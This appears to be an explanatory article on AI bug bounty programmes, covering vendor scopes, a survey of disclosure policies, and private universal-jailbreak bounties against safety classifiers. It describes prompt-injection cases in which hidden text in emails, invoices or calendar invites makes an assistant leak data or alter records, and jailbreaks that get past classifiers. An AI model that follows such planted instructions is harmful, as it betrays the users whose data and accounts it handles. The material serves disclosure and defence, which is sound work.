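# Bug bounties for AI systems: running them and using what they find

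## What a bug bounty is and what changes when the product is an AI system

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for valid reports of flaws in a product, under rules the organisation sets. It can be open to anyone, only to researchers the organisation picks, or only to its own staff. The practice developed in software security, where a typical report describes a way to break into a system or read somebody else's data. Since 2023 the large AI vendors have also offered bounties on their chatbots, models and agents, keeping some of the old terms and working out others as they went.

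The argument for paying for bug reports is that payment attracts new reporters. When Google began to pay for flaws in its web applications in November 2010, most of the staff who guessed the first week's total expected about ten valid reports, but Google received 43. Mein (2012), in *Celebrating one year of web vulnerability research*, added that the vast majority of these first reporters had never sent Google a bug before it offered payment. By the time Mein wrote, over 200 people had reported more than 1,100 legitimate issues, and Google had rewarded 730 of them with a little over $410,000, or about $560 each. Roughly half of the rewarded bugs were in software that Google had not written itself but had acquired along with some 50 other companies.

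### From scope to disclosure

A conventional bounty begins with a published scope, in which the supplier lists the systems researchers may test, the methods they may use, and what they must not do, such as deleting data, flooding a service with traffic or tricking employees. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, describes this process in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with the US National Security Agency and counterparts in Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The document covers disclosure in general and does not discuss payment. The agencies want the scope to be as wide as possible, because real attackers ignore its limits, but they also want researchers to exploit a weakness only as far as needed to confirm it exists. The policy should include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against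 researchers who follow the rules in good faith.

A researcher who finds something sends in a report, usually with a proof of concept, a small demonstration that the attack works. The supplier acknowledges the report, ideally within two or three business days. In triage, staff check the report, reproduce the behaviour, rate its severity and pass it to the team that can fix it. The agencies advise suppliers to let the researcher test the fix and to search the product for other weaknesses of the same class. The supplier then publishes an advisory and a record with a CVE identifier, the standard public number for a known vulnerability. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, adds one more phase, in which whoever runs the software installs the fix, because the customer is exposed until then.

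A bounty adds payment to this sequence. Some programmes pay once triage has confirmed a report, and others wait until the problem is fixed. The amount normally rises with severity. OpenAI (2023) opened its first bounty with rewards from $200 for minor findings to $20,000 for exceptional ones.

A bug bounty without the payment is a vulnerability disclosure programme, which provides a channel and a set of rules for reporting flaws. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (2020) required US federal civilian agencies to set up a disclosure programme but did not require them to run a bounty. CISA noted that a reward may attract people who would not otherwise look for flaws, but may also bring in more poor reports. The directive also barred agencies from limiting their disclosure programmes to vetted researchers, whereas the organiser of a bounty may choose who takes part.

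In one definition of *penetration testing* collected by NIST, the US standards institute, evaluators mimic real attacks to find ways around the security features of an application, system or network. The client usually pays them for their time, whether or not they find anything, and can tell them where to look. Bounty hunters look where they expect to earn something. A month with few bounty reports is therefore weak evidence that the product is sound, since it may only mean that nobody tried very hard.

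An in-house red team consists of employees who play the adversary. NIST's *red team exercise* defines the term as a simulated attempt to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes, carried out to assess its security capabilities as a whole. An in-house team can work with internal documents and unreleased systems that few companies would show to outsiders. Its results can also shape a bounty. Google (2023) drew on its AI red team's exercises to decide which AI reports it would reward.

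### The terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Any condition or behaviour of an AI system that violates a safety, security or other policy, whether or not an attacker is involved | A housing-benefit chatbot regularly gives applicants the wrong deadline. |
| Vulnerability | A flaw that lets an attacker break a security property, such as the confidentiality of another user's data | Changing one number in a web address opens another customer's chat history. |
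| Jailbreak | An input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should refuse | A user rewords a refused request for weapon-making instructions until the model answers it. |
| Universal jailbreak | One technique that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of forbidden requests | A single method gets answers to ten forbidden questions on unrelated subjects. |
| Direct prompt injection | Instructions that a user enters to override those the developer gave the system | A shopper types a message that makes a store's assistant print its confidential discount rules. |
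| Indirect prompt injection | Instructions hidden in material an AI system reads, which it then follows against its user's interest | Hidden text in an incoming email causes an assistant to forward private messages to the sender. |
| Agent | An AI system that acts through tools | An assistant reads a supplier's invoice and enters the payment in the company's accounts. |

People in the field use these terms more loosely than the table does. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting form, treats "flaw" as the broadest term, like the table. But it defines a vulnerability as any set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and notes that safety engineers call much the same thing a hazard. The table's narrower meaning is closer to CISA's, which ties vulnerabilities to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, its data or its users. The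 narrower meaning is more useful here because many AI programmes pay for vulnerabilities and reject other flaws.

Jailbreaks and injections are easy to confuse because both work through text, but they differ in who gets hurt. A person who jailbreaks a chatbot is the attacker and usually gets the forbidden output on their own screen. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker may never touch the product. Google built its 2023 criteria around this difference. It would pay for an injection that changes a victim's account without the victim seeing it, but not for a jailbreak in the reporter's own session.

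### What changes with an AI system

People disagree about whether AI flaws need their own rules. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a study of the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, describes both positions. One is that AI flaws are special because they exploit rules a system has inferred from data, rather than instructions people wrote, as in conventional software. The other is that only the outcome matters, so a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it works through a database query or a prompt. The second view is hard to fault in such cases, but a company that looks only at outcomes will still run into four practical problems.

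The most immediate change is that outputs vary between runs. A language model usually picks each next word partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same input can produce a harmful action on one attempt and a harmless reply on the next. Conventional software has intermittent bugs too, but they are the exception. Suppose an attack works on one attempt in ten and the attempts are independent. A triager who tries it ten times will see nothing about a third of the time and may close a valid report, while an attacker who tries it thirty times has about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. A programme therefore needs to know the reproduction rate, which is the share of repeated attempts in which the behaviour occurs, and decide how high it must be for a report to qualify. OpenAI (2026) chose 50% for third-party injections that hijack a user's agent.

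When the product is an AI system, there may be nothing to patch. A clear early example is a contest Twitter held in 2021 on the model that cropped pictures in its feed. The model predicted which part of an image people would look at, and the picture was cropped around that part. Twitter gave participants the code and asked them to look for harms. According to Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*, the winning entry showed that the model tended to favour slimmer, younger, feminine and lighter-skinned faces, and another entry found that it preferred English to Arabic script in memes. No engineer had programmed these preferences. Twitter concluded that they seemed to be in the core model, which had learned from records of human eye movements, and that such biases often come from the training data. Its main remedy, begun a few months before the contest,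 was to stop cropping most pictures automatically.

A vendor with a more valuable product can seldom withdraw the feature. It can instead retrain the model, add filters or limit what an agent may do, but each of these can reduce a behaviour without removing it. CERT/CC's account of remediation allows for "other mechanisms" where a software patch is not available. It is harder for an AI vendor to check that a fix is complete, though, because a model that now refuses the reported wording may still fail on a paraphrase.

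An AI system can produce harmful content even when its security is intact, as when a chatbot explains how to make a weapon. Security teams have tended to leave such cases to others. Google's 2023 rules, for example, sent jailbreaks and false answers to a separate reporting channel. The policies that Piao and colleagues read put prompt injection in scope far more often (71%) than jailbreaks (27%) or hallucination (17%), the invention of false statements. Yet most of the 320 publicly recorded incidents involving AI vendors that they compared with the policies concerned content safety. The comparison probably overstates the gap, since journalists and users supply many of the records and can see an offensive answer much more easily than a stolen file. Still, it suggests that a programme limited to security will miss much of what the public complains about.

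Finally, responsibility for fixing a flaw is split differently. In CERT/CC's scheme, the vendor prepares the fix and the deployer installs it. In a custom integration, a company builds an assistant or agent by connecting a vendor's model to its own data, prompts and tools. If a hidden instruction in an email causes this assistant to send out customer records, one cause is the model's tendency to follow such text, which only the model vendor can train the model to do less. Another is the company's decision to give the assistant both the records and an outgoing mailbox. The company is a deployer to the model vendor and a vendor to its own customers, so it may have to receive a report, fix part of the problem and pass the rest to the model vendor.

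Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was, because one model may be sold through a website, an API and other companies' products. Most existing report forms collect only the model's name or leave the rest to free text. When a flaw affects several vendors, the finder has to notify each one separately. Piao and colleagues describe a research team that reported an invisible text-encoding trick to the makers of various commercial language systems. The team got little response, and most of the makers did not fix the flaw at the time.

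Of the 264 vendors in the study, 96 had no disclosure channel of any kind for such a report. The sample excludes businesses that merely put a chatbot on their website, so the figure doesn't cover the far larger number of companies that deploy AI products without making them.

### How the programmes developed

Netscape was already paying for bugs in a test version of its browser in 1995. On 1 November 2010, Google announced that it was extending the scheme for its Chrome browser to sites such as YouTube, with a top reward of $3,133.70 (Prince, 2010, *Google Expands Vulnerability Program to Web Applications*). The earliest explicit mention of AI that Piao and colleagues found in a vendor's disclosure policy dates from 2018.

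Twitter's one-off contest ran from 30 July to 6 August 2021, and Tech Brew (2021) reported $7,000 in prize money. Twitter (2021) kept the contest separate from its security bounty and warned that bias reports sent to the security programme by mistake would not count.

OpenAI opened its security bounty on 11 April 2023 on Bugcrowd, a commercial platform that handles submissions and payments. The bounty had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. In October 2023, Microsoft launched an AI bounty worth up to $15,000, with the AI features of its Bing search engine as the first product in scope. Google published its criteria for AI reports on 26 October 2023, as an extension of its existing bounty.

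On 8 August 2024, Anthropic announced a bounty programme for jailbreaks, offering up to $15,000 for universal ones against a safeguard system it had not yet released. Its *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* describes an invitation-only bounty for model safety issues that the company was already running on HackerOne. Axios therefore seems to have been slightly wrong when it reported, in *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), that no technology company then had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in chatbot output.

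On 25 March 2026, OpenAI added a public Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. It excluded jailbreaks, which it left to occasional private campaigns.

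## Deciding which findings to pay for

A company can define the scope of a bounty for a conventional website mostly by listing addresses, but for an AI product it also needs to list the behaviours that count. Almost anyone can get a chatbot to give a wrong or offensive answer, so a programme can't afford to pay for each one. The published rules of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft differ in wording, but all three companies pay mainly for attacks that hurt somebody other than the person typing.

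### OpenAI's Security and Safety bounties

OpenAI divides reports between two programmes. The Security Bug Bounty covers conventional vulnerabilities, including anything that lets users reach features or data beyond their permissions. The newer Safety Bug Bounty covers other abuse and safety risks in three categories: agentic risks, proprietary information, and account and platform integrity.

In its agentic risks category, OpenAI pays for indirect prompt injections, which it calls third-party injections, if they make an agent such as ChatGPT Agent leak the user's sensitive information or do something harmful. It also pays if one of its agents performs a forbidden action on OpenAI's own website at scale. For other harmful actions by agents, the reporter must show that the harm is plausible and material. The category also covers the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting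 models to outside tools, but researchers testing it must respect the terms of whoever runs the tool.

In its proprietary information category, OpenAI pays for model outputs that reveal company secrets related to reasoning, and for flaws that expose other secrets. Its account and platform integrity category covers ways to bypass controls on automated use, manipulate the signals that make an account look trustworthy, or evade a ban. Problems in both categories usually harm OpenAI itself.

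OpenAI requires third-party injections to reproduce at least 50% of the time, and gave no reason for choosing that figure. The minimum spares triage staff from chasing rare events, but it is a poor measure of danger. An injection that works one time in five would not qualify, yet an attacker who emailed it to 1,000 people could expect to hijack about 200 of their assistants if each assistant read it once.

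The flaw must also lie in the design or implementation of an active product, and there must be clear steps for dealing with it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*. Researchers must own any account they use as the victim in a test. OpenAI said it wanted to reward bug fixes and could not reward requests for general product improvements. It considers findings outside the three categories case by case, again looking for a direct path to user harm and a discrete remedy.

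Some findings could fit either bounty. An agent hijack that leaks a user's email breaks confidentiality, so it is a vulnerability by the usual definition, but OpenAI lists it under Safety. The Safety and Security teams therefore both triage submissions and can move a report to the other programme, depending on its scope and which team owns the problem. A researcher who picks the wrong form should not lose the reward for that mistake, which could happen in Twitter's 2021 contest.

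OpenAI raised its Security rewards in late 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) mentions no change in what qualifies, but OpenAI plans short campaigns for newly launched features, with separate bonus pools.

### Google's test of whose account changes

Google made the opposite choice about organisation. It had handled AI reports under its Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program, which pays for ways to misuse a product's features. On 6 October 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a separate AI programme, with one set of rules and a single reward panel for both abuse and security issues. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, Google treats an issue as AI-related if interaction with a language model or other generative system is an integral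 part of it. An ordinary flaw in Gmail's login page would not qualify just because Gmail has AI features.

The programme has eight categories. According to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, the most serious covers attacks that change a victim's account or data and clearly affect security. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists other attacks that qualify, among them:

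- leaking sensitive information without the user's approval
- stealing a model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour
- tampering persistently with a victim's AI environment
- using server-side features without authorisation
- planting page code that makes phishing on a Google-branded site convincing.

A report can qualify for a bounty from Google if it shows that hidden instructions in a calendar invitation make its assistant, Gemini, delete a victim's appointments when the victim asks for a summary of the week. The victim has lost data, and Google can check what changed. If a user instead persuades Gemini to write an insult it should have refused, only that user sees it and nobody's account has changed. Google doesn't pay for reports of this kind and asks users to send them through the product's feedback button.

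Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which governed AI reports before the change, already distinguished injections from jailbreaks in this way. Google applied similar reasoning to other attacks. It would pay for extracting a product's hidden initial prompt only if the prompt contained sensitive information. Poisoning training data qualified only if the model's output then changed a victim's account or data, a condition Google (2023) had set in its first AI criteria.

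Press reports disagree about whether Google's 2025 programme covers prompt injection. SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine list it with jailbreaks among the exclusions, while TechRadar lists it among the vulnerabilities covered. They probably differ because Google defines its categories by an attack's effect. An injection that alters a victim's data qualifies, but one that only changes what the model writes is a content issue.

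Kotsovinos and Flynn justified the feedback button by pointing out that it records details such as the user's context and the model version, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and plan training that changes the whole model.

Google has since changed its bounties in other ways. From 1 December 2026, once a flaw is fixed, its main programme automatically publishes the report if it earned a large reward. Its separate open-source bounty stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed the reviewers (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). The freeze did not cover the AI programme, but it shows that a company can only keep a type of finding in scope if its staff have time to read the reports.

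### Microsoft's products and flaw types

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers the consumer version of Copilot, which researchers must test from a personal account. They can test it on the web, in the Edge browser on Windows, in the phone apps, in Windows itself, and on WhatsApp and Telegram.

Microsoft lists 14 types of vulnerability. Twelve are familiar from ordinary web security, such as code injection, faulty access control and cross-site scripting (getting a victim's browser to run an attacker's code). The two specific to AI are inference manipulation (interfering with a model's response) and inferential information disclosure (working out protected information from how a model responds). Microsoft pays only for flaws that are of at least Moderate severity, work on the latest version, and have a demonstrable security impact on the service.

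Microsoft normally won't pay for an injection that affects only the attacker, or for a leak of the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives the model. It also excludes cases in which Copilot generates fake output for a researcher's code without running it, which a reporter can mistake for real output. Researchers can submit harmful content through the same portal, under the label "AI derived harm", but it typically earns no bounty.

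A less noticeable exclusion covers any category of vulnerability for which Microsoft is "actively investigating broad mitigations". This saves Microsoft from paying for repeated reports of a problem it is already working on. But the rules do not name the categories, so a researcher may do the work before learning that the finding is excluded.

Microsoft revised the Copilot rules 15 times between their launch in October 2023 and April 2026. For example, it added WhatsApp and Telegram in February 2025 and removed a vulnerability type called model manipulation that September. In October 2026, Microsoft (2026) introduced "Complete" and "Not Complete" assessments of reports across its bounties. These assessments concern a report's quality more than its subject.

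A finding outside the Copilot rules may still earn a reward under Microsoft's general award policy. In 2025 Microsoft began rewarding serious findings that none of its individual programmes covered, including flaws in eligible open-source and third-party components. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* reports that this led to more than 300 additional reports and over $800,000 in awards.

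### What 264 vendors accept

Few vendors have rules this detailed. Piao and colleagues, at the University of Edinburgh, narrowed lists of AI products from Gartner, a market research company, to 264 vendors. They looked for each vendor's reporting policy on its website, on bounty platforms and through search engines, and found 168 documents, some little more than an email address.

Forty-eight vendors mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. Two researchers independently coded a sample of 100 passages and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The researchers also compared older versions of the policies and found 205 AI-related changes up to August 2025, more than half of them to scope or eligibility.

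The 96 vendors without a reporting channel made up 36% of the total, and only 18% of vendors mentioned AI. About 40% ran a paid bounty. Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three profiles:

- Proactive (46 vendors): the vendor states how it handles AI reports. Nine of these actively encourage them, 29 add AI to their ordinary rules, and eight accept AI reports through a separate, unpaid channel.
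- Silent (115): the vendor has a policy or contact address but does not mention AI.
- Restrictive (103): the vendor rejects AI reports or has no channel at all.

The last label is a little misleading, because 96 of the 103 vendors had no channel and only seven refused AI reports. A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI isn't necessarily refusing them either. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had no AI terms in its policy but had fixed an injection that let an attacker run code. The totals are also slightly inconsistent, since the 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refuse AI reports add up to 53, more than the 48 said to mention AI.

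The table gives the number of times that policies put each type of flaw in or out of scope.

| Flaw type | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Defined by the security property broken** | | |
| Data access | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Authentication | 2 | 0 |
| System integrity | 5 | 1 |
| Supply chain | 4 | 1 |
| Resource consumption | 1 | 1 |
| **Defined by the attack on the model** | | |
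| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Model extraction (copying a proprietary model) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning (tampering with training data) | 6 | 1 |
| Inference (deducing private data from outputs) | 4 | 1 |
| Adversarial example (an input altered to fool the model) | 4 | 1 |
| Data leakage | 4 | 2 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| **Defined by what the product generates** | | |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
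| Information disclosure | 7 | 2 |
| Policy violations | 4 | 1 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |
| Others | 3 | 4 |

Vendors accepted flaws in the first group 29 times out of 32, in the second 40 times out of 58, and in the third 25 times out of 50. They accepted hallucination one time out of seven, or 14%. Piao and colleagues give 17% in their summary, apparently because they divided the one acceptance by the six exclusions.

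These numbers are small, and some of the contrast comes from wording. One policy might classify an injection that exposes another customer's records as prompt injection, while another might classify it as a data access flaw, which is far more likely to be in scope. A researcher with such a finding would do well to describe the exposed records first.

The survey also didn't cover vendors' private programmes, and parts of it are out of date. It listed OpenAI among the vendors with an unpaid channel for AI issues, which stopped being accurate when OpenAI opened its Safety bounty in 2026.

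When vendors explained an exclusion, eight said the impact was too small or had not been demonstrated, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five cited poor reproducibility and four cited low risk. Only two, including OpenAI, said they could not patch the problem. That reason gets much more attention in the debate about jailbreaks than in the policies.

### Should a public bounty exclude jailbreaks?

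Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives three reasons for leaving jailbreaks out. They typically affect only the user's own session, so their impact is hard to assess. Duplicates are hard to identify, which matters because Google rewards only the first person to report a bug. Any model may also have an infinite number of jailbreaks, so stopping them all may be infeasible. Google conceded that jailbreaks do real harm and that researchers had consistently asked it to include them.

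The argument that only the user's own session is affected is right for most jailbreaks. A user who asks for an insult and gets one hasn't been wronged. The argument fails if the output helps the user hurt other people, as usable instructions for a biological weapon could. Vendors already pay for some findings where the harm comes later and outside the session. OpenAI, for example, rewards reports of ways to evade a ban, even though no other user needs to be present when the banned person gets back in.

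It would be better to judge a jailbreak by whether its output gives the user a dangerous ability they would otherwise lack. OpenAI and Google have used similar tests to reject reports. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that only return information a search engine would easily find, and Google's older rules excluded harmful acts that were already possible with other tools. A programme could use the same test to accept jailbreaks that do give the user a new dangerous ability.

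Deduplicating reports is difficult administrative work because two prompts with no words in common can rely on the same trick, while two that look alike can defeat different safeguards. If the triager gets it wrong, the vendor pays twice for one discovery or denies a researcher a reward they earned. The workload is also growing. Google's *Expanding Transparency* puts duplicate reports at 15 times the 2023 level, now that AI agents both find vulnerabilities and write the reports.

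Google pays for prompt injections, even though attackers can reword them as easily as jailbreaks. Injections are manageable because each one leaves a path that staff can compare: the document the product read, the tool it used and the data that changed. A jailbreak leaves less of this evidence, but a vendor could still treat two jailbreaks as duplicates if a single change stops both. Google planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, partly to learn how to classify and deduplicate them. Its 2025 rules still excluded jailbreaks, so this work had evidently not changed Google's policy by then.

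The most serious objection to an open bounty is that the supply of jailbreaks is endless. Repairing a faulty database query closes that hole, but after a jailbreak is fixed, a paraphrase may still work, and the vendor can't tell how many more it will have to buy. Software bounties aren't expected to remove every bug either, though. A jailbreak report is worth paying for if the resulting change makes the next attack noticeably harder to find. This is more likely for a universal jailbreak, which exposes a weakness across many requests, than for one embarrassing answer.

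Anthropic and OpenAI have acted on that distinction. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* describes at least two limited programmes in which Anthropic has paid for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI has a permanent bounty for universal jailbreaks that defeat its biological safeguards, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push*. OpenAI accepts only approved applicants, who must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

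Relying on free feedback also has a drawback, because skilled researchers will presumably spend less time on findings that earn nothing. Payment attracted new reporters to Google's web bounty in 2010. Google's point about metadata is not a strong reason to withhold payment, because a paid report can contain the same details. Microsoft, for example, has Copilot researchers type a short command that returns the conversation's ID, which they include in their report.

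Piao and colleagues found that discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41% of the public incidents they examined, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such issues. They advise vendors to track these problems through dedicated reporting channels and by monitoring use, but do not recommend paying for reports. This seems right for ordinary jailbreaks, provided somebody reads the reports. For universal jailbreaks that produce dangerous help, Google's reasons justify limiting who takes part and which subjects count, but not refusing to pay anyone.

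### A scope test

A company writing its own rules can decide most cases by asking who is harmed, whether its staff can reproduce the behaviour, and whether there is a discrete fix.

To answer the question about harm, the company should name who would lose something if a stranger used the flaw, and what they would lose. The victim can be the company itself. If the flaw affects only the person who deliberately asked for the output, and the output gives them no new way to hurt others, the report belongs in the feedback channel.

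If a company publishes a minimum reproduction rate, such as OpenAI's 50%, researchers know when a report is ready to send. The company should make an exception for leaks of other people's data, because a single confirmed leak is a breach even if it never happens again. Server logs may confirm a leak that repeated attempts fail to reproduce.

A discrete fix is a change that a particular team can make and then check, such as removing a tool, adding an approval step or correcting a document. "Make the model more careful" doesn't count. The fix doesn't have to cure the underlying weakness. No vendor can promise that a model will never follow hidden instructions, but a company can require approval before its email assistant sends anything to a new address. Many injections pass this part of the test because there is usually an action to block. Most jailbreaks fail it, even though they exploit the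 same tendency to follow text, because the text itself is the harm.

The invented cases below show how the answers combine for a company that has built an assistant on a vendor's model.

| Finding | Who is harmed | Reproduced? | Discrete fix | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an invoice makes a purchasing assistant change a supplier's bank details | The company and the supplier | 14 of 20 attempts | Require approval for new bank details | Pay |
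| A shopper gets a store's assistant to write a rude poem | Nobody | Every attempt | None | Feedback channel |
| An assistant shows a customer somebody else's order | The other customer | Once, confirmed in the logs | Limit each session to the customer's own records | Pay |
| A tester extracts a system prompt that contains nothing secret | Nobody | Every attempt | None needed | Do not pay |
| A housing-benefit chatbot gives the wrong deadline | Applicants | 18 of 20 attempts | Correct the source document | Pay, if the rules cover flaws without an attacker |
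| A universal jailbreak gets weapon-making help from a store's assistant | The public | 9 of 10 attempts | Only at the model vendor | Pass to the model vendor |

The big vendors' public bounties would generally reject a report of the wrong deadline, since no attacker is involved. The organisation that runs the chatbot has more reason to pay for it, because its own applicants miss the deadline and it can correct the document the same day.

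For the universal jailbreak, the company has to decide who contacts the model vendor. Microsoft tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's model directly to OpenAI. Piao and colleagues advise companies that build on someone else's model to either forward such reports or disclose which AI services they use and point researchers to the right policy. Forwarding is usually safer for a custom integration, because an outsider may not know which model is behind the assistant, let alone which version was running on the day of the test.

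## Private bounties for universal jailbreaks

OpenAI and Anthropic keep their private jailbreak bounties manageable by giving every researcher the same challenge and paying for techniques that work on all or a large part of it.

### How a jailbreak becomes a payable finding

The vendor writes a fixed list of questions its model should refuse, and names the model and product to attack. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), for example, a researcher had to find one prompt that got GPT-5.5 to answer five questions on biological safety. The prompt had to work in Codex Desktop, an OpenAI application, from a clean chat and without setting off moderation.

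These conditions make entries comparable. A clean chat contains no earlier messages, so the researcher can't weaken the model's refusals over a long conversation first, and staff can repeat the attempt exactly. Requiring a single prompt rules out using a different trick for each of the five questions. Naming the product matters because a vendor may protect the same model differently in different applications.

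A "universal" jailbreak here usually only has to work across questions about one dangerous subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, explains why breadth within a subject is worth paying for. Making a weapon takes many steps, and someone without training needs detailed and correct help with nearly all of them. They also can't tell when an answer is wrong, so a trick that unlocks a single answer is of little use to them.

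The vendor also needs a way to decide what counts as an answer, because a model can avoid refusing and still produce nothing useful. Sharma and colleagues had a model without safeguards answer each question, then used its answers to generate a rubric listing the key points of a useful response. A language model checked how many of these points appeared in each researcher's output, which passed if it scored at least half of the unguarded model's average.

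This makes grading fast and repeatable, but the rubric did not reliably separate harmless background knowledge from information that would help an attacker. Answers could also gain points just by being long. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the most successful entries had mainly exploited the grading, and that many high-scoring outputs were much less helpful than their scores implied.

### OpenAI's biology bounty

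OpenAI's private campaigns each focus on a particular type of harm, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026). The biology campaign began with ChatGPT agent. OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 to the first researcher whose single prompt got answers to ten biology and chemistry questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) repeated these terms for GPT-5.

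| Start of testing | Target | Questions | Reward for a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 29 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Ten, on biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| 16 September 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten, on biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| 28 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | Five, on biology | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | A set biology challenge | $50,000 |

The GPT-5.5 round looks easier to win because it had five questions instead of ten, although the questions may have been harder. OpenAI no longer listed a prize for using several prompts but could still make smaller awards for partial success. Testing ran until 27 July, according to heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*.

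On 9 July, before that round had finished, OpenAI (2026) turned it into a standing programme and doubled the reward for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. After 27 July the programme covered only GPT-5.6, with later models to follow. Researchers with an existing ChatGPT account can apply at any time by giving their name, affiliation and experience.

OpenAI's announcement included no results from the earlier rounds, and no winner seems to have been named publicly since. Participants in the GPT-5.5 round can't disclose results either, because their non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, model responses, findings and communications. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI doubled the reward because nobody had won it, or because somebody had and the company wanted more reports of that quality.

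### Anthropic's programme on HackerOne

Anthropic's programme targets its Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen what the user types and what the main model writes. They block anything that looks dangerous and can stop a response partway through. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what content is allowed and forbidden.

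The top reward has risen from $15,000 in August 2024 to $35,000 in the March 2026 rules. In between, Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for breaking an unreleased version of the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When that round ended in May 2025, its participants moved to a new programme for Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) lists four aims. One is to find universal jailbreaks in deployed systems that have Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, the stricter safeguards it uses for models that might help someone make weapons of mass destruction. Another is to assess those safeguards continuously. A third is to test whether Anthropic's monitoring detects an attack, because an attacker has less time to use a jailbreak that quickly sets off an alarm. The fourth is to provide one legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks already circulating in public.

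Researchers can apply to Anthropic's program at any time. Those accepted join through HackerOne, sign a non-disclosure agreement, and receive a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a model with the same classifiers as Anthropic's most advanced live model. The reward depends on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are, and Anthropic is the only judge. Anthropic pays for each novel universal jailbreak, while OpenAI's 2025 and GPT-5.5 rounds offered the full prize only to the first winner.

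### What the classifier tests found

In the 2024 bounty, Anthropic tested a prototype of the classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sharma and colleagues received 800 applications and invited 405 people, and about 183 of them took an active part over two months. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). Anthropic usually gives the cautious figure of "over 3,000".

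None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even with only half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Nine contained more than six answers at that level, but none contained more than five when Sharma and colleagues required full detail. Anthropic still paid $95,000, almost all of it for partial successes, so a vendor needs a budget even for a round that nobody wins.

One report appeared to succeed until staff found that the system had kept sending text, up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), after a classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a jailbreak because the classifier had worked. But an attacker would still have received the text, so the bounty had found a real flaw in the product.

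The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which would have made it useless as a product. Anthropic then built a version that refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the model did without classifiers. This version blocked over 95% of a set of machine-generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone, but these attempts are a weaker test than attacks by people who adapt to the model's responses.

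Human attackers did better in February 2025, when Anthropic put a classifier-guarded model online for a week and let anyone try to break it. The challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the blog post that accompanied the paper, reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and roughly 3,700 hours of work. Four entrants cleared all eight questions, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline. It had announced two prizes worth $30,000 on the third day, but paid $55,000 so that all four entrants received money.

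The open test took fewer hours than the private one and still produced a universal jailbreak. The two tests aren't directly comparable, though, because the questions were different and an automatic grader gave participants much faster feedback than a real attacker would get. The grader also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic calculated that rerunning it would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions.

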